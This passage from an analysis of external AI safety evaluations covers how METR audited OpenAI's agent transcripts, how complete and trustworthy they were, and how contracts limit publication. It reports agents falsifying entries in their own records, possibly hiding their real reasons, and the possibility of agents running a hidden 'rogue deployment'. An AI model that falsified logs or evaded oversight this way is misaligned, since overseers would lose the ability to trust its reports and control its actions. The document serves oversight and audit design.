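METR had asked for broader data on August 3, but offered to continue without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue, saying that collecting everything METR wanted would take a lot more time. After the check showed how much was missing, OpenAI assembled a wider set for the third visit. It used a simple rule that included every run of the test from July 7 to 13, by either model, whose transcript mentioned the message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already among the 285, so METR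 had about 1,300 in total.

The wider set changed METR's findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their records. It could also work out who had read and written which messages, and therefore the order of events.

An evaluator should therefore insist on choosing the search rule, or at least on a rule simple enough for an outsider to judge what it leaves out. The developer should run the rule on all its stored records and report how many match. An evaluator without direct access to the developer's systems, such as METR in its work with OpenAI, still can't see whether the developer searched everything, so it needs a second record of the same events to check that nothing is missing.

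### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

The message board was such a record. With the wider set, METR drew another 100 random messages and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the moment each was written. The search found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more, it identified the agent that was probably or clearly responsible but not the action, and it could not trace the remaining message.

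The limit on missing messages is calculated the same way as the limit on deception after a series of clean runs. An evaluator who checks 100 random messages and traces all of them still can't rule out that about 3% are missing. In a set of 63,000 messages, roughly the number METR identified on the board excluding files, that would be about 1,900.

| Random checks | Messages not traced | Share that could be missing (95% upper limit) |
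|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

METR, whose result is in the third row, concluded that agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is a fair reading of the best estimate, 99%, but the sample alone supports a lower limit of only about 95%.

Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had sometimes reset and erased recent steps. METR therefore estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity. The 93 exact matches are consistent with that estimate, though with 100 checks the true figure could be as low as about 87%.

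A sample of messages also covers agents that post often better than agents that rarely post. If 100 agents had each posted one message, a random draw of 100 from 63,000 messages would have about a 15% chance of including any of them. An evaluator worried about a few unusual agents should also sample by agent, for example by listing every name on the board and checking whether each has a transcript.

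Agents that never used the board would not appear in either check. METR found that some had communicated elsewhere, though its searches suggested this was a small minority of the traffic.

Missing a match during tracing makes the records look less complete than they are, as when METR found three authors and OpenAI found six. False matches are worse for a safety conclusion because they make the records look more complete than they are, so a person should check some of the matches that an AI agent reports.

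Most evaluations have no message board, but they often have some other record to compare with the traces, such as a billing log, a list of test runs or the evaluator's own log of the prompts it sent. The agreement should entitle the evaluator to one such record that the people selecting the traces did not prepare.

### What "unredacted" can prove

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign that they weren't. Such a statement is useful because it commits the company to a specific claim, which makes a false statement riskier than silence, and because it gives staff a reason to check the files before handing them over.

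But it only covers what people at the company did to the files in the set. It would have been just as true of the 285 transcripts that contained less than a third of the activity, and it would be true of a transcript that lost an hour of work in a reset, because nobody removed that work.

Even an unredacted record may be inaccurate. Agents had created false entries in at least 96 of METR's transcripts, or about 7%. The false entries METR noticed were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. As with any trace, an agent may also have left out its real reason for acting.

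The agreement should therefore ask for separate statements about separate facts:

- No person or program removed or changed text in these records, except as listed.
- The records include every run that matches the agreed search rule.
- The developer knows of no resets, failures or tampering that affected them, except as listed.

The evaluator can then test some of these statements. METR obtained exact times for 20 agent actions from OpenAI and used them to check its reconstructed timeline. Records from outside the company are better evidence. Hugging Face reported that it cut the agents' access on July 13, and the transcripts also showed them losing access that day. If OpenAI had altered the transcripts around that date, it would have had to keep them consistent with a record it did not control.

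A developer can make later changes to traces easier to detect by computing a digital fingerprint, called a hash, of each trace when the model writes it and depositing the hashes with a third party. Changing one character of a trace changes its hash, so a matching hash would prove that the trace had stayed the same since the deposit, though not that it was complete or honest to begin with.

### Interviews

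METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the data and how they interpreted the agents' behaviour. One said that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why so many joined in. METR might never have learned about this training from the transcripts, but investigating it was out of scope.

According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo Research's agreement for its embedded evaluation at OpenAI, Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

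The rule protects against publishing one person's mistaken memory, but it also requires the employer to confirm any critical remark, so interviews become mainly a source of leads. An evaluator that accepts the rule should set a deadline for each attestation and make sure it can request the records needed to confirm what employees say. The agreement should also let employees speak without a manager in the room.

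### Redaction and the thirty excerpts

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. In return, it agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. The two sides looked for wording to describe each redaction, and METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

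METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the traces. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others and marked them with curly brackets. A paraphrase has the same weakness as a trace summary, because the reader has to trust someone else's interpretation. METR was sometimes unsure what part of a passage meant.

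A limit on the number of excerpts is a crude way to protect secrets, because one sentence could reveal a training method while fifty others reveal nothing. Letting the developer object to particular passages, with a reason for each, would be better. If the developer insists on a limit, the evaluator should choose which excerpts to use and reserve enough for the findings readers are most likely to dispute.

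Redactions can also make a calculation impossible to check. METR first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they reached the message board, but it considered that too high and settled on 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change. The lower figure may well be right, and it agrees with the message tracing, but readers can't check how METR arrived at it.

OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made edits in response. Such edits are harder to monitor than redactions because readers can't see them in the final text. An evaluator could give dated drafts to a trusted third party, who could later check whether the findings had been softened during review.

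### Who decides what the public can read

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 were stricter than the August terms. They required the evaluator to get written approval before publishing anything from its work. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator could have needed permission to explain why it had not seen a trace. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, but a model may be out of use by then. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts.

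The agreements of November 2026 give evaluators more freedom. Apollo Research agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The complete version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

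But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under that rule, METR could have reported very little about the July incident, since the main model was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. An evaluator should refuse such a clause if the safety claim concerns internal use. The clause does less harm for other claims, particularly if it ends when the model is released.

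METR handled private evidence differently for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes access to four developers' models, non-public information about their safety measures, and a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence became public, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

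| | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Transluce pilot, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Four-week assessment window | Six days on site | Six weeks on site |
| Models open to queries | Each company's most capable internal models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model in the incident | A handful, including at least one internal-only model |
| Raw traces | Yes | Yes, about 1,300 transcripts | Yes |
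| Control over publication | Companies approve use of their private information | OpenAI can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

The first two columns show the trade-off fairly clearly. In the spring, METR could test the most capable models, but the companies kept the right to withdraw without public notice. In August, it could not query the main model but had detailed records of a real incident. Despite approval rights, the Frontier Risk Report contains an uncomfortable finding, that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people knowing. In both cases, METR said it knew of no important redactions beyond those it had noted.

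On October 13, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought control over what independent auditors publish. According to Radar Digital's summary of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

A developer with the right to approve the whole report can prevent anyone from reading it, whereas cutting a trade secret can leave the finding intact. Anthropic may have less reason to trust a new evaluator with its secrets, but new evaluators are also the least able to refuse its terms. Letting the developer redact only for reasons listed in the agreement would address the concern about secrets without giving it a veto.

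The November agreements didn't satisfy the critics either. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference that an outside opinion on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does at least set out protocols for resolving disputes, attesting to what employees say and timing disclosure, which earlier evaluators had to settle as they went along.

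OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, one of its principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible if an evaluator's report describes an attack that others could copy, but it is a weak reason to delay a finding that a model deceives its users, who would benefit from knowing. The agreement should set a fixed publication date and allow a delay only for details that would help an attacker.

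The agreement also has to say who settles disputes. Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee is independent of management, but it belongs to the foundation's board. An outside expert both sides name in advance would be more neutral, and a deadline of a few days would keep a dispute from using up the time for the evaluation.

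### If the work stops early

A developer may end an evaluation for a legitimate reason, such as a security breach, or because the results are bad. Outsiders need enough information to tell which reason applied.

Transluce promises to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, which is the closest the published agreements come to a safeguard. It doesn't say whether it could still publish this if the pilot ended before the final report. An evaluator should settle this before the first visit, with a clause such as: "If either side ends the work early, the evaluator may publish the agreed questions, the dates of access, the requests the developer refused and the questions left unanswered." Publishing these details doesn't require quoting a trace, so a developer can't easily object that it would expose trade secrets.

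The agreement should also require the developer to preserve the traces and the model version after the evaluation ends, so that a regulator or a second evaluator can take over. It should allow the evaluator to keep its own notes in secure storage.

The agreement needs a separate exception that lets evaluators report serious dangers. The 2025 excerpts from OpenAI allow disclosures that the law requires, but evaluators may have no legal duty to report what they find. An evaluator who discovers that a model is sabotaging its developer's safeguards should be free to tell a regulator, even if the developer has ended the work and objects to any public report.
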